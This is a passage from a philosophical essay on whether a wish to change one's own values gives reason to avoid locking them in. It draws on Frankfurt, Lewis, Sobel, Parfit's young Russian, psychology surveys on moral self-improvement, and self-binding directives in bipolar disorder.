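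This is the most promising of these accounts for Ben, if he has such a policy. Suppose he rereads his strongest critics every few years, keeps friends who disagree with him and avoids promises that would tie him to his present views. His wish to grow then shapes his life in a way that a passing thought about self-improvement does not. But a zealot might have an equally settled policy of never reading heretics. And even if Ben's policy shows what he really wants, it does not follow that he wants it more than he wants to protect animals. A policy that organises one person's life also has no obvious authority over the centuries after that person dies.

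In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), the philosopher David Lewis defines a value roughly as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He takes valuing something to be desiring to desire it, which is a second-order desire. An addict may desire a drug without valuing it, because he wishes he didn't desire it. On this view a person's second-order desires are her values, so they don't need authority over her values. But a wish for one's values to change is then a third-order desire, because it is about what one desires to desire, and Lewis's definition gives it no special place.

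Others doubt that even second-order desires have special authority. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, reports an argument by the philosopher Michael Smith against Humeans, who trace people's reasons to their desires. Smith argues that Humeans have no rationale for going by second-order desires rather than by whichever desire is stronger.

### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is a white boy who travels down the Mississippi with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is theft. He resolves to turn Jim in, but when he meets men hunting for runaways, he can't bring himself to do it. He lies to protect Jim, and afterwards he blames himself for being weak.

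The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck deserves moral credit for this. His time with Jim has taught him to see Jim as a person, though he has never put it to himself in those words, and this makes him unwilling to betray Jim. Huck disowns this better motive and endorses the worse one, so if people had reason to follow only the desires they endorse, he would have had reason to turn Jim in and none to protect him.

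Frankfurt has a partial reply, since he allows that people can accept a motive in "weary resignation" as well as with approval. Later in the novel, Huck decides to help Jim even if he goes to hell for it, and by then the motive is arguably his own. But Arpaly's point also applies to the earlier scene, in which Huck still regards his sympathy as a failing. Lewis could say that under ideal conditions, which might include vividly imagining Jim's life as a slave, Huck would not value turning him in. That seems plausible, but then the authority comes from the ideal conditions, and Huck's actual second-order desire is a mistake.

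An anti-realist cannot say that Huck's sympathy was right independently of anyone's attitudes, but she can prefer it, as most readers do. This preference may affect how readers see him. According to research described on the Experimental Philosophy Blog, people tend to think that a desire an agent rejects is part of the agent's true self when it is to do something good but not when it is to do something bad. Readers who feel that the sympathetic boy is the real Huck may therefore be approving of his sympathy rather than noticing something about the structure of his will.

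The case should also worry people who want to grow. Huck wanted to be a better boy by his town's standards, and if he had succeeded he would have become crueller. The change in him came from a first-order feeling that his higher-order wishes opposed. If he could have edited his desires and had always let his higher-order wishes decide, he would have deleted that feeling. Similarly, if Ben wants his values to change only through careful argument, he may dismiss an unexplained sympathy that he would have done well to follow.

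### Letting present wishes choose how to reflect

A person's wishes about her values could also have authority by determining how she should reflect. Idealizing subjectivists need to specify a reflection procedure, meaning the conditions and steps under which a person reconsiders her values. Most include something like full information. Carlsmith finds this appealing but doubts that information is enough. For example, it would not settle Giovanni's conflict about suits and drowning children. A fully informed person might also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny machines like mirrors. This version can explain the world's appeal only by saying that it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. The ordinary Carlsmith could create that world or one full of happy puppies,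 and no further fact seems to settle whether he should trust the galaxy-sized version.

Perhaps he should use whatever procedure he now prefers. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for AI, relies partly on this idea, since it refers to the people we wish we were. Carlsmith sees three problems with it.

1. People's wishes about reflection conflict. Someone may want to trust her strongest intuitions and also want a simple, consistent set of principles, with no settled view about how to trade one off against the other. She can't use her preferred procedure to decide, because she doesn't have one yet. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to vote on the matter using the best rule. Many people have no plan for working out their values at all, and the procedure they picked might depend on the weather or on which books they happened to have read.
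2. These wishes have not earned priority over first-order attitudes. Carlsmith's Harriet has a sadistic desire for a co-worker to fail, and wishes she didn't have it. It is natural to assume that her ideal self would lose the sadism and keep the wish, but both are desires, and it is unclear why the one about desires should win. This is Watson's objection again, applied to the choice of a procedure.
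3. If present wishes fix the procedure, nothing can show that those wishes were mistaken. Suppose a woman endorses a way of reflecting and then learns that it would lead her to stop valuing friendship. She might accept the result, but she might also decide that there was something wrong with the procedure. A rule that gives her present wishes about reflection the final say leaves no room for the second response.

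Harriet's case is persuasive partly because most people dislike sadism. If she instead felt spontaneous kindness towards her co-worker and wished she were more hard-hearted, she would be in much the same position as Huck. The argument from order would then favour the hard-hearted version of her, but few people would naturally call that version ideal.

Franklin and colleagues point out that the usual conditions for ideal preferences, such as rational reflection, full information and plenty of time, are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, so a procedure that required calm would be biased against them from the start.

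The third problem matters most for lock-in. Someone who wants to grow because her present values may be flawed has the same reason to doubt her present ideas about how to reflect. Carlsmith notes that some people would happily choose a procedure that fixed their beliefs early and never let them learn much. If their wishes about reflection are beyond criticism, no one can object that they would have chosen differently if they had known more.

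### Letting ideal wishes choose instead

Using the procedure that a person would choose if she were wiser is circular, because she needs some procedure to determine what a wiser version of her would be like. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting system is the one that the best voting system would elect.

Looking for a procedure that people would choose again after going through it is not enough to escape the circle, because a great many bad procedures would pass that test, including some that amount to brainwashing. If a procedure turned someone into a person who cared only about making paperclips, she would probably be glad of it, because it led her to care about the only thing that now seems to her worth caring about. A religious retreat might likewise be so effective that everyone who attended came away grateful. The test can still rule out some procedures, since we have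 some reason to distrust a procedure if people regret it by the standards it gave them.

Adding checks does not produce a natural stopping point either. Carlsmith considers defining his values as what ten copies of himself would want after a thousand years of thought, with another ten copies reviewing each step for a thousand years. He then asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. Someone checking a sum can reasonably stop at some point, because more checks are tedious and the answer is probably right. Here the procedure is supposed to make the answer right, so there always seems to be a reason to replace the procedure he chose with a better one.

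Many different procedures may lead to similar values. Carlsmith thinks that would be convenient but sees no guarantee of it. Partial agreement would still be useful. Hardly any version of himself he might take seriously would want to spend its life eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake for him. Similarly, the leader might find that every kind of reflection she respects would make her less cruel, even if different kinds would lead her to different views about art.

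Where the procedures disagree, Carlsmith suggests treating his possible future selves as advisors. He can listen to some more than others, and he tends to trust them less as they become harder to understand. No procedure gives them authority over him, so he has to choose how far to defer. The leader is in a fairly similar position, so if she stops listening and locks in her values, she is not necessarily mistaken about what she values.

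### Why informed desires might matter anyway

Sobel offers a more modest defence of idealization that does not depend on meta-preferences. He is replying to the philosopher David Enoch, who argued that subjectivists have no good reason to prefer ideal desires to actual ones. Enoch compares a person's desires to a watch. Replacing the battery makes sense because there is a correct time for the watch to match. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no such reason to replace it. Subjectivists think that desires make things good for a person, so they seem to have no independent standard for improved desires to match.

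Sobel replies that a desire can match or fail to match what its object is really like. Suppose a woman longs to marry her high school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible. In a sense, she doesn't really want that marriage, because she wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, even though he would love it if he tried it. Informed desires are, in Sobel's words, "more genuinely for their object", and a subjectivist can prefer them for that reason without assuming that anything is good independently of desire.

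This seems to me a good answer to Enoch, and it gives the leader a reason to learn that does not depend on any wish to grow. Sobel is thinking of more than facts about how to achieve existing aims, since tasting pineapple can give a person a new desire. The leader may want a future full of a certain kind of art without having a realistic idea of what living in it would be like. If her aims rest on a poor forecast, she should hesitate to fix them forever.

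The defence has limits. Sobel is discussing what is good for a person, although he thinks the argument extends to reasons for action. His account requires an accurate forecast rather than a new character, and some forecasts may be impossible. In earlier work he argued that nobody could accurately compare all her possible first kisses, because after a few she could no longer experience another as a first kiss. Even when the leader's desires are as well informed as they can be, she may still be torn between two of them or want to become someone else. Sobel's argument provides no way to resolve the conflict or decide how much weight to give the wish.

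### What ordinary weight leaves

Even without special authority, meta-preferences are still preferences, so an anti-realist's wish to grow gives her a reason in the same way her love of art does. Smith's argument against favouring second-order desires does not support ignoring them.

Ben's reason to keep his values open doesn't depend on higher-order desires having special authority. Openness was his better choice because he cared so much about growing. Special authority would make a difference for Cara, whose other concerns narrowly outweigh her desire to grow. If higher-order desires always overrode other desires, she would have to keep her values open even though she would prefer, all things considered, to lock them in. It is hard to see why an anti-realist should accept that.

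If higher-order desires have no special authority, a desire to keep one's current values can't veto change either. A zealot's wish to keep his faith whatever he later learns is just one of his desires, and his curiosity or his affection for an unbeliever can outweigh it. First-order values can count for or against lock-in. The leader's concern about suffering may give her more reason to reconsider her values, but if a rival is likely to seize power while she reflects and treat animals far worse, the same concern could lead her to lock in her values now. Her wish to grow would still count against this, but it would change her decision only if it were strong enough.

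## How many people want their own values to change

Premise 2 of the argument from wanting to grow is that a person's present values include a wish for those values to change. Psychologists have asked tens of thousands of people whether they want to change something about themselves, and most say yes. But they mostly want to change their temperament, for example to be less anxious or more organised. Psychologists have asked much less often whether people want different values, and the evidence so far suggests people are more content with their values than with the rest of their personality.

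### Living up to values and changing them

Suppose Nadia and Omar both say they want to be better people, and both think honesty matters a great deal. Nadia is ashamed of the small lies she tells at work and wants to lie less. Omar has never thought hard about when kindness should come before honesty. He would like to, and he hopes his view will shift if he finds good reasons. Only Omar has a growth meta-preference, because Nadia wants to live up to the values she already has rather than change them.

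Locking in Nadia's present values would not frustrate her wish, and might even help her if the new system rewarded honesty. Locking in Omar's would frustrate his wish, provided he also wants the future to follow the view he ends up with. The argument therefore depends on people like Omar, but psychologists who study moral improvement usually have people like Nadia in mind. In *Moral Improvement of Self, Social Relations, and Society*, a review of this research, Leach and Iyer (2024) take the moral ideal as given and ask what motivates people to close the gap between how moral they are and how moral they could be.

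Some wishes are hard to classify. Someone who wants to be more compassionate might want to act on sympathy they already feel, or to start caring about creatures they now ignore. Only the second would change their values, and most surveys do not distinguish between the two.

### Wanting a different personality

Most research on self-change uses the "Big Five", a standard model that describes personality by extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. Hudson (2018) reports that on ordinary rating scales, roughly 85–95% of people say they want more of each trait. Most earlier studies had used students, so for *Do People's Desires to Change Their Personality Traits Vary With Age?*, Hudson and Fraley (2016) surveyed 6,800 adults aged 18 to 70. Older people were slightly less likely to want change, but at every age at least 78% wanted more of each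 trait.

People can agree on a rating scale that they would like to be calmer without committing to change, and other research gives a lower figure. *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* (Gander and Wagner, 2023) reports that an average of 60% of young adults across many countries want to change their personality. In *Who in the World Is Trying to Change Their Personality Traits?* (2021), Baranski, Gardiner and colleagues asked 13,278 college students in 55 countries about changes they were trying to make. Among students who described their goal, about 30% were trying to become more emotionally stable, 20% more conscientious, 16% more extraverted and 14% more agreeable. Becoming more agreeable is the closest of these goals to a moral one.

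People who want to change their personalities tend to change, but not by much. *Change Goals Robustly Predict Trait Growth* (2020) estimates that over 16 weeks, people who strongly wanted to become more extraverted or emotionally stable gained about 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people differ) more in that trait than people whose desire to change was average. For agreeableness and openness, the extra gain was about 0.05.

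All these studies measure personality traits, so they provide little support for premise 2. A shy woman who becomes outgoing may still care about the same things. Openness to experience is the most relevant trait because it includes curiosity about unfamiliar ideas. Someone who wants to be more open may hope to find ideas that change her mind. But openness also includes imagination and a taste for art, and she may only want more of those.

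### Wanting to be more moral

In the best-known study of moral character, *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020), the psychologists Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin asked 800 people to rate their own personalities and say how much they wanted to change on each trait. Some traits were moral, such as honesty, compassion and fairness, and others were nonmoral, such as anxiety and sociability. Sun and Goodwin also asked 958 people who knew the participants well to rate the participants and say how they wanted them to change. Both groups wanted less change in the moral traits than in the others. The second group wanted much the same changes as the participants, but smaller ones.

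The difference was larger when participants named their top three goals. In one of the two samples in *When deciding how to improve our personalities* (Reynolds, 2020), 48% included becoming less anxious and 44% becoming less depressed. Only 9% included becoming more compassionate, and 3% becoming more moral in general.

Perhaps people see little need to improve because they think they are already good. Sun and Goodwin allowed for this by comparing traits on which people rated themselves similarly, and the difference remained. But those self-ratings are probably too generous. *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* describes a survey of 187,957 people in 11 European countries, who thought words like "honest" and "faithful" described them better than words like "clever" and "wise". If nearly everyone overrates their own honesty, adjusting for self-ratings cannot fully correct for the error. The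 acquaintances' answers are a useful check, though participants nominated these acquaintances and probably chose people who liked them.

Complacency is not the whole explanation. People who described themselves as unsociable usually wanted to be more sociable, but people who rated themselves low on a moral trait were less inclined to want more of it. They seem to have recognized the shortcoming without being much bothered by it.

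This is discouraging for the argument from wanting to grow, but the evidence is indirect. Sun and Goodwin measured whether people wanted to become more honest or fair, which is mainly Nadia's wish. Omar might rate himself as very honest, have no wish to become more so, and still want to find out whether he values honesty too highly.

Sun, Wilt and colleagues (2023) later asked 1,818 people to describe one change that would make them more moral (*How and Why People Want to Be More Moral*). The question presupposed that there was such a change, so the answers show which moral improvements appeal to people, not how many people want to improve. The most common goal was to be more compassionate, and people more often wanted to do more good than to do less harm. According to PsyPost's *New study provides insights on people’s motivations to be moral*, the researchers acknowledged as a limitation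 that they asked about possible improvements, not ones people were already attempting.

Some participants wanted to be more open-minded, Sun said in *Motivations for taking the moral high ground* (Washington University in St. Louis). Of the wishes in these studies of moral character, this is the closest to Omar's. But a person can want to listen more patiently to her opponents without expecting or hoping to be persuaded.

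### Improvement for the sake of happiness

In the same project, the best predictor of how motivated people were to make a moral change was how much they thought it would benefit their own well-being. Sun said that nearly half of 952 respondents were most motivated to become more moral for their own sake, and 16% for the sake of their immediate family. Fewer were motivated mainly by the good of friends, acquaintances or people in general.

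*People Prioritize Well-Being Over Morality in the Context of Self-Improvement* reports three further studies, with 252, 303 and 301 participants, that help explain why moral traits come low on people's lists. Participants particularly wanted to improve traits that they expected to make them happier or help them achieve their goals, and they expected moral improvement to do this less. People who placed more value on an outcome, such as a certain kind of well-being, were also more likely to want the traits they thought would bring it.

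This pattern fits the goal-preserving agents that Omohundro and Bostrom describe better than it fits Ben. If Nadia wants to be kinder because she thinks kind people are happier, her kindness is a means to something she already values, and she might lose interest in it if she found an easier way to be happy. If the leader of a dominant state had such a wish, she could lock in her concern for happiness and lose nothing by it.

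But some people who say they want to be more moral for their own sake may mean that they want to be able to respect themselves. That wish is more like Carlsmith's wish to understand and choose what he does with his life, and guaranteed happiness would not satisfy it.

Gander and Wagner examined a wider range of traits, using a list of 24 positive traits called "character strengths", which include moral ones such as fairness and others such as zest and creativity. Their two online samples were 2,792 German-speaking adults who had signed up for a programme to increase their well-being and 6,787 English-speaking adults who had taken a free character test. Participants rated how much they wanted to change each strength on a scale from "much less than I currently am" to "much more", with "no change" in the middle.

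On average, people wanted more of all 24 strengths, but their wish for more honesty, kindness, fairness, forgiveness and humility was weaker than average. Gander and Wagner confirmed that the more closely a strength was linked to moral character, the less people wanted to change it. But when they took other features of the strengths into account, the link to morality no longer predicted what people wanted, while the link to well-being still did. People may have nothing against moral improvement itself and just expect other changes to benefit them more.

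Part of the first study avoided the weakness of hypothetical questions by giving participants a choice with consequences. Gander and Wagner had 1,018 participants each choose one strength to work on for eight weeks, from the five they most wanted to increase. Self-regulation was the most popular choice at 16%, followed by zest at 14% and hope at 12%. Only 3% chose honesty, 1% kindness, and fewer than 1% fairness. These choices resembled the ratings, although the programme's promise of greater well-being may have steered participants towards zest and hope.

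People usually want more of the strengths they lack, but spirituality was an exception. Those low in it rarely wanted more, while those who were already spiritual wanted to become more so. Of the 24 strengths, spirituality is perhaps the most like a commitment to a view of what matters. If people treat their values in general as they treat spirituality, they will want to deepen the commitments they have and feel little attraction to others. That would weaken premise 2, but a single strength is weak evidence that people treat their values in general this way.

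### When a wish for empathy changes moral views

People may also acquire new moral views while trying to change something else. *Moral Migration* describes a study in which researchers asked people whether they wanted to become more empathic and then followed them for 15 weeks. The participants were 414 volunteers (Brooks, 2020, *The unintended consequence of becoming an empathetic person*). Most wanted to feel more concern for others and, especially, to get better at seeing other people's perspectives. Those who wanted this tended to become more empathic faster than those who didn't.

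Each week the researchers also measured how participants felt about five "moral foundations" (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity). American conservatives tend to draw on all five, while liberals mainly emphasise care and fairness. As participants became more empathic, their moral outlook shifted towards the liberal pattern. William Chopik, one of the researchers, said that people may not have intended this.

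People in this study wanted to change a trait, but something very like their values changed too. For example, a woman who cares a lot about loyalty and authority might practise seeing other people's points of view to get on better with her daughter, and four months later care less about loyalty and more about fairness. The study does not show whether people are more often delighted or dismayed by such a change. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to try to become more empathic, so something else in participants' lives, such as a new group of friends, might have changed both their empathy and their moral views.

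The case suggests a weaker form of premise 2. Even people with no wish to revise their values may want things that are likely to change those values, such as closer relationships. If they would be content with the result, they have less reason than Ann to lock in their present values. But being content with a change is weaker than wanting it, and would not support scores like Ben's.

### Asking about values directly

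To ask people whether they want different values, psychologists need a way to measure the values they have. Most use a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022) summarise in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*. Schwartz treats values as broad goals that guide people's lives, and his theory lists ten basic ones. It arranges them in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting values on opposite sides. The circle has two main dimensions:

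| One side | Opposite side |
|---|---|
| Openness to change: independence, novelty and excitement | Conservation: tradition, conformity and security |
| Self-transcendence: concern for the welfare of others | Self-enhancement: personal success, status and power |

In Schwartz's theory, people everywhere hold all these values to some degree but differ in how much importance they give to each. A change of values is therefore a change in importance, as when someone comes to care more about tradition and less about success, for example.

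A few studies have asked people directly how they feel about their values. In *Integrating content and structure aspects of the self* (2014), Roccas, Sagiv and colleagues asked 337 students about discrepancies in how they saw themselves, and found that these were smaller for values than for traits. In an experiment with 80 students, participants thought values were harder to change than traits. The researchers also asked 99 high school students about their traits and values, and how much they wanted to change each. The students' values predicted which traits they wanted to change, but their traits did not predict any wish to change their values.

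This is what we would expect if people mostly use their values to judge the rest of themselves. A student who values achievement wishes she were more hardworking, but a lazy student does not usually wish he valued achievement less. The finding concerns what shapes such wishes, not how common they are, which a sample of 99 teenagers could not settle for people in general.

Russo and colleagues go further, writing that people are satisfied with their values and "not motivated at all to change them". They think this is because values represent what people find desirable and lie close to their ideal selves. This may explain why few people want to give up a particular value, but it does not rule out a wish like the philosophy student's, which is not for any particular change. A comparison between values and traits also cannot support a claim as strong as "not at all".

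Russo and colleagues mainly review 25 experiments in which researchers tried to change people's values, often by making concern for others seem more important. Some of the experiments succeeded. The review calls these changes "voluntary", but the experimenters chose which values to promote, and most of the participants were university students. The experiments are much weaker evidence that anyone wanted their values to change than that values can change.

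Values and traits change differently, which is another reason not to treat the trait surveys as a substitute for surveys about values. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* reports that people's most important values are much more stable over time than their less important ones, whereas traits change to a similar extent whether they are strong or weak. The values people would most want to lock in are therefore probably the ones they change least. This stability could have many causes besides a wish to stay the same, but it makes it risky to infer that someone who wants to be less anxious would also welcome a change in what she cares about most.

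Familiarity may make people more content with what they have. Leach and Iyer describe an experiment in which Americans judged their military's use of torture more justified when they read that the practice was 40 years old than when they read it was new. People who approve of a practice because it is old may feel less need to reconsider it as time passes.

### Valuing openness and expecting to change

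Schwartz's category of "openness to change" covers valuing independence and novelty, which is different from wanting one's own values to change. Researchers have found support for his theory in over 80 countries, and people in all of them give at least some weight to independence and novelty, but this doesn't show worldwide support for premise 2. A man may love adventure and independence and want to go on loving them all his life. Someone who puts tradition first may belong to a tradition that prizes self-examination.

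There is probably still some connection. A person who values independence of thought has a reason to oppose any lock-in that works by forbidding questions, whether or not she wants her own answers to change. A person who values tradition above almost everything seems more likely to want to keep her current values. Most people value both, so many may have mixed feelings about lock-in. Older people tend to give more weight to conservation and less to openness, so feelings about lock-in may also shift with age.

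People can also expect their values to change without wanting them to. In *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, Foad, Maio and Hanel (2021) asked people to rate how important various values had been to them in the past, were now and would be in the future. The first three studies had 414 participants in total, all British students, and the fourth had 520 members of the public. In all four, people saw their values as changing.

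The students thought that most of their values were becoming more important to them. The main exception was conservation values, whose ratings changed little. The students expected to care more about helping others and also more about wealth, power and success, although people who come to care more about one of these usually come to care less about the other. Most expected to hold their present values more strongly, without having to choose between them.

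The best-known research on such predictions is by Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson. They asked some people how much their basic values had changed over the past ten years and others how much they expected their values to change over the next ten. The first group reported more change than the second group predicted. In 2013, the psychologists named this pattern the "end of history illusion". They also found it for personality traits.

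Foad and colleagues point out that this research recorded how much people thought their values changed, but not in which direction. No participant rated past, present and future together. When they asked for all three, students often saw a smaller rise from present to future than from past to present, which fits the illusion. But comparing memories with predictions does not show which is wrong. People might underestimate how much they will change, or exaggerate how much they have already changed.

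If people do underestimate future change, they will misjudge how much is at stake in lock-in. If Ben wrongly put the chance that reflection would change his values at 10% instead of 30%, he would estimate his expected gain from openness at 0.6 instead of 1.8, and he might lock in his values to avoid a fairly small risk. If Ann made the same error, she would estimate her expected gain from lock-in at 0.8 instead of 2.4, and might not bother to lock hers in. The illusion is a reason to distrust people's confidence that they will stay the same, but it doesn't make them want to change.

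### Who answers, and what they are asked

Much of the evidence comes from students and volunteers, and people who take character tests or join self-improvement programmes are probably keener on change than most. Women made up 79% of Gander and Wagner's first sample and 67% of those who gave their sex or gender in the second. There are also cultural differences. Leach and Iyer cite research suggesting that Japanese people tend to be more self-critical than Western psychologists assume is normal. They also describe a study in which researchers asked students how they would respond to failures at work or school. Trying to improve themselves was the most common response in Hong Kong and the least common in Israel. These were failures of achievement, so it is unclear whether the difference extends to morality.

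A more basic problem is that the students surveyed are not the people who would decide about lock-in. The leader of a dominant state has probably spent years defending her values in public and using them to win power. Surveys of students don't show whether she would be less willing than a first-year student to revise those values, or whether she would have learned from experience how often she is wrong.

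People also like to give answers that make them look good, which could bias the results in either direction. It sounds admirable to say that one wants to be more compassionate, and this may explain some of the very high figures for wanting to improve. But people who would welcome a change of mind about morality might deny it when a researcher asks, because saying they want different values may sound like admitting that something is wrong with the ones they have.

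A survey that asks people at length about personal growth could create some of the enthusiasm it is meant to measure. In one of Foad and colleagues' studies, 92 students rated their values, some for the present only and others for the past, present and future. On a scale from −1 to 7, the students who rated all three periods gave openness values an average of 5.02 for the present, compared with 4.03 for those who rated only the present. Thinking about their lives over time seems to have made them value novelty and independence more.

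Asking people whether they want to change is also a poor way to find out how strongly they want to stay the same. A participant who ticks "no change" may be content, or may never have thought about it. Either attitude is much weaker than the wish of someone who takes a vow so that she will keep her commitment even if she later changes her mind.

A survey to test premise 2 could ask people to imagine that, after years of careful reflection and without being manipulated, they came to care much less about something they care about now, such as animals. It could then ask whether they would want the world to follow their present view or the later one, and how much of what they now care about they would give up to make that happen. Ann would choose her present view and Ben the later one. Their answers would be relevant to premise 2, but they would still be guesses about people Ann and Ben had not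 yet become.

The survey should then ask the same person to imagine that reflection led her to care much more about animals. Many people might welcome that change and reject the first. If so, they want to become better by the standards they already have, and a leader who felt that way could lock in those standards and allow only changes that count as improvements under them.

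## Vows, Ulysses contracts and the wish not to change

A nun who vows lifelong obedience wants to stay faithful even if she one day stops seeing the point. Her wish to keep her values is a conserving meta-preference. The argument from wanting to grow cannot exclude it, because under premise 1 it gives an anti-realist a reason in the same way as a wish to revise her values would.

Suppose Dina has the same present values as Ann, who cares only about whether those values win. Dina would also see losing them as a betrayal, so she gives 0 to a future under changed values, whereas Ann gave it 2. With the same 30% chance that reflection would change her values, openness is worth 7 to Dina and lock-in is worth 10. Her wish to stay the same gives her an extra reason for lock-in, which gains her 3 points compared with 2.4 for Ann.

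### Weakness and conversion

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster used an episode from Homer to explain self-binding, which means restricting one's own later choices. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs to be let go. For Elster, people bind themselves when they make one decision now so that they are more likely to carry out another later. They have to change something in the outside world, as Ulysses does with the ropes, rather than just make a private resolution.

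Ulysses binds himself against weakness. He expects the Sirens' song to overwhelm him briefly and thinks that what he begs for then will be a mistake, and afterwards he will agree that it was. A person who binds himself against conversion, by contrast, expects his later self to be calm and well informed, and to disagree with him sincerely, perhaps for the rest of his life.

Only the second kind of binding conflicts with a wish to grow. Ben could bind himself against weakness in order to grow, for example by paying in advance for a philosophy course he might otherwise be too lazy to finish.

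Expected regret is one way to distinguish Ulysses from a young radical who binds his later self. Hinchman (2010) explains in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* that Bratman thinks someone who forms an intention must expect that he won't regret carrying it out and that he will regret not doing so. Ulysses meets both conditions, but a young radical who expects to become a contented conservative does not, because he expects to regret what his younger self made him do.

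But Hinchman shows that you may not regret an act even though you had no reason to do it. He starts from the philosopher Gregory Kavka's puzzle, in which a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you ill for a day or two. You would be paid before noon whether or not you then drank it, so you would have no reason to drink it, and knowing this seems to make it impossible to form the intention. Hinchman adds that you have an important lecture to prepare, and that stopping to reconsider would be worse for you than the illness. Now you would not regret drinking the toxin without reconsidering, and you would regret stopping to reconsider. You meet both of Bratman's conditions, but you still have no reason to drink it. A lack of regret therefore supports following through only if it is connected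 to whatever made the act seem worth doing.

### The young Russian

The best-known case of binding oneself against conversion comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973). Parfit imagines a nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist. By middle age he has become cynical, and he asks her to revoke the document.

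Parfit compares this with asking a friend never to give you cigarettes, even if you beg. The friend can ignore your begging because addiction clouds your judgment. But the landowner is of sound mind, and most people think that such a person can always release others from promises they made to him. If he can't release his wife, that must be because she made her promise to someone else. She may feel that the young man she married is gone, and that doing what her husband now asks would betray that young man.

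Parfit thinks the wife's way of thinking is more plausible if personal identity consists in connections of memory, intention and character, which can weaken over time. We could then divide a life into successive selves, as historians divide a nation's history into periods. He says this view of identity supports her way of thinking, but he doesn't claim that it proves her right.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that the same view undermines the young man's plan. On Parfit's account, a promise binds only the self who makes it, so when the young Russian signs away land that his later self will inherit, he commits somebody else. His wife has probably also changed over twenty years, so her own promise may have lapsed. The landowner he becomes has kept many of his memories, traits and projects. Since she made her promise to the whole man and not just to the socialist in him, the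 landowner may still have some power to release her. Beck also suggests that she is now the young man's widow, and therefore no longer the wife whose consent the document requires.

The point about the inheritance is the most serious of these. If the landowner is a different person, the young man had no right to dispose of the landowner's property. If he is the same person, it is hard to see why he can't change his mind.

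*Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard's reply to Parfit, supports the idea that the Russian is still the same person. She thinks people have practical reasons to regard themselves as one agent over time, since they have one body to act with and most of what they care about takes years. A person can even change drastically and remain the same agent if she brings the change about herself. Korsgaard does not discuss the Russian here, but her account suggests that it matters how he lost his ideals. If he reread the socialists and decided that they were wrong about land, the change is his own and he can release his wife from her promise. If someone drugged him, he arguably can't. Gradual corruption by a comfortable life is somewhere in between.

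*How should we treat our future selves?* also favours the landowner. Its moral theory of prudence gives a person's future self a right to an "open present", in which she can pursue her own principles. An anti-realist may find this right attractive, but anti-realism does not require the young Russian to respect it if he does not care about it.

An anti-realist should probably say that which self has authority depends on somebody's values. The young man has reason to bind himself because he cares about the peasants, and once he is a landowner who cares about other things, he has reason to seek release. His wife has to decide by her own values, which may include loyalty to his younger or older self and concern for the people who would get the land.

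Many readers side with the young man, perhaps partly because they like his ideals. In the 1984 version of the story that Beck quotes, the young man calls the landowner his "corrupted later self", but in the 1973 version he says only "later self". Suppose instead that a young aristocrat fears becoming a socialist, and makes his wife promise never to let him give his land away. Years later he becomes a socialist and asks her to release him from the promise. The two cases have the same structure, but fewer readers would want her to refuse.

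The leader of the dominant state is in the young Russian's position, except that she doesn't need anyone's consent. If she wants to bind herself against conversion, premise 1 gives her a reason to do it, and her later self's objection would not be enough to defeat that reason.

### Patients who ask others to overrule them

Some people with recurrent mental illness make self-binding directives, also called Ulysses contracts. While she is well, the patient tells clinicians to treat her in a future crisis even if she refuses at the time.

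*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports on a survey that a British charity sent to its mailing list. Of 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 77% thought it was a good idea for clinicians to follow a patient's advance plan even if she no longer agreed with it during an episode, 13% were undecided, and 10% thought it was a bad idea.

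The researchers also examined written explanations from 565 of these people, 82% of whom were in favour. Among those in favour, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking. One described becoming suicidal during each episode and being convinced that these were "my true desires". This person wanted nobody to listen to them when they were unwell.

Of the 65 who explained why they opposed the directives, about half had practical worries, such as a plan going out of date. Forty per cent said that their thinking when unwell could still be valid, and the same proportion worried about rights or autonomy. One respondent enjoyed being manic, describing it as a happy and productive state in which they moved their life on in important ways. They feared that a psychiatrist would press them to agree in advance to treatment for mania as well as for depression.

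The 77% figure may overstate support. Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list, patients and carers together, completed a questionnaire, and the question began with the statement that "some people" thought self-binding was a good idea. The figure is also weak evidence of support for binding against conversion, because most respondents seemed to assume that a directive would apply only when illness had taken away their ability to decide about treatment. Someone can want doctors to ignore what she says during a psychotic episode and still expect to revise the directive when she recovers.

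The Netherlands has had a legal framework for these directives since 2008, but few people have completed one. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, attribute this to complicated procedures and a lack of knowledge and support, so the low uptake is poor evidence that patients don't want them. They interviewed seven patients who had a directive, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. Most of the patients and professionals thought the main benefit was greater autonomy. One patient said that deciding in advance let her keep some control in a situation where she would otherwise lose it all. The policy expert had seen just having a directive give some patients enough peace of mind to continue treatment voluntarily.

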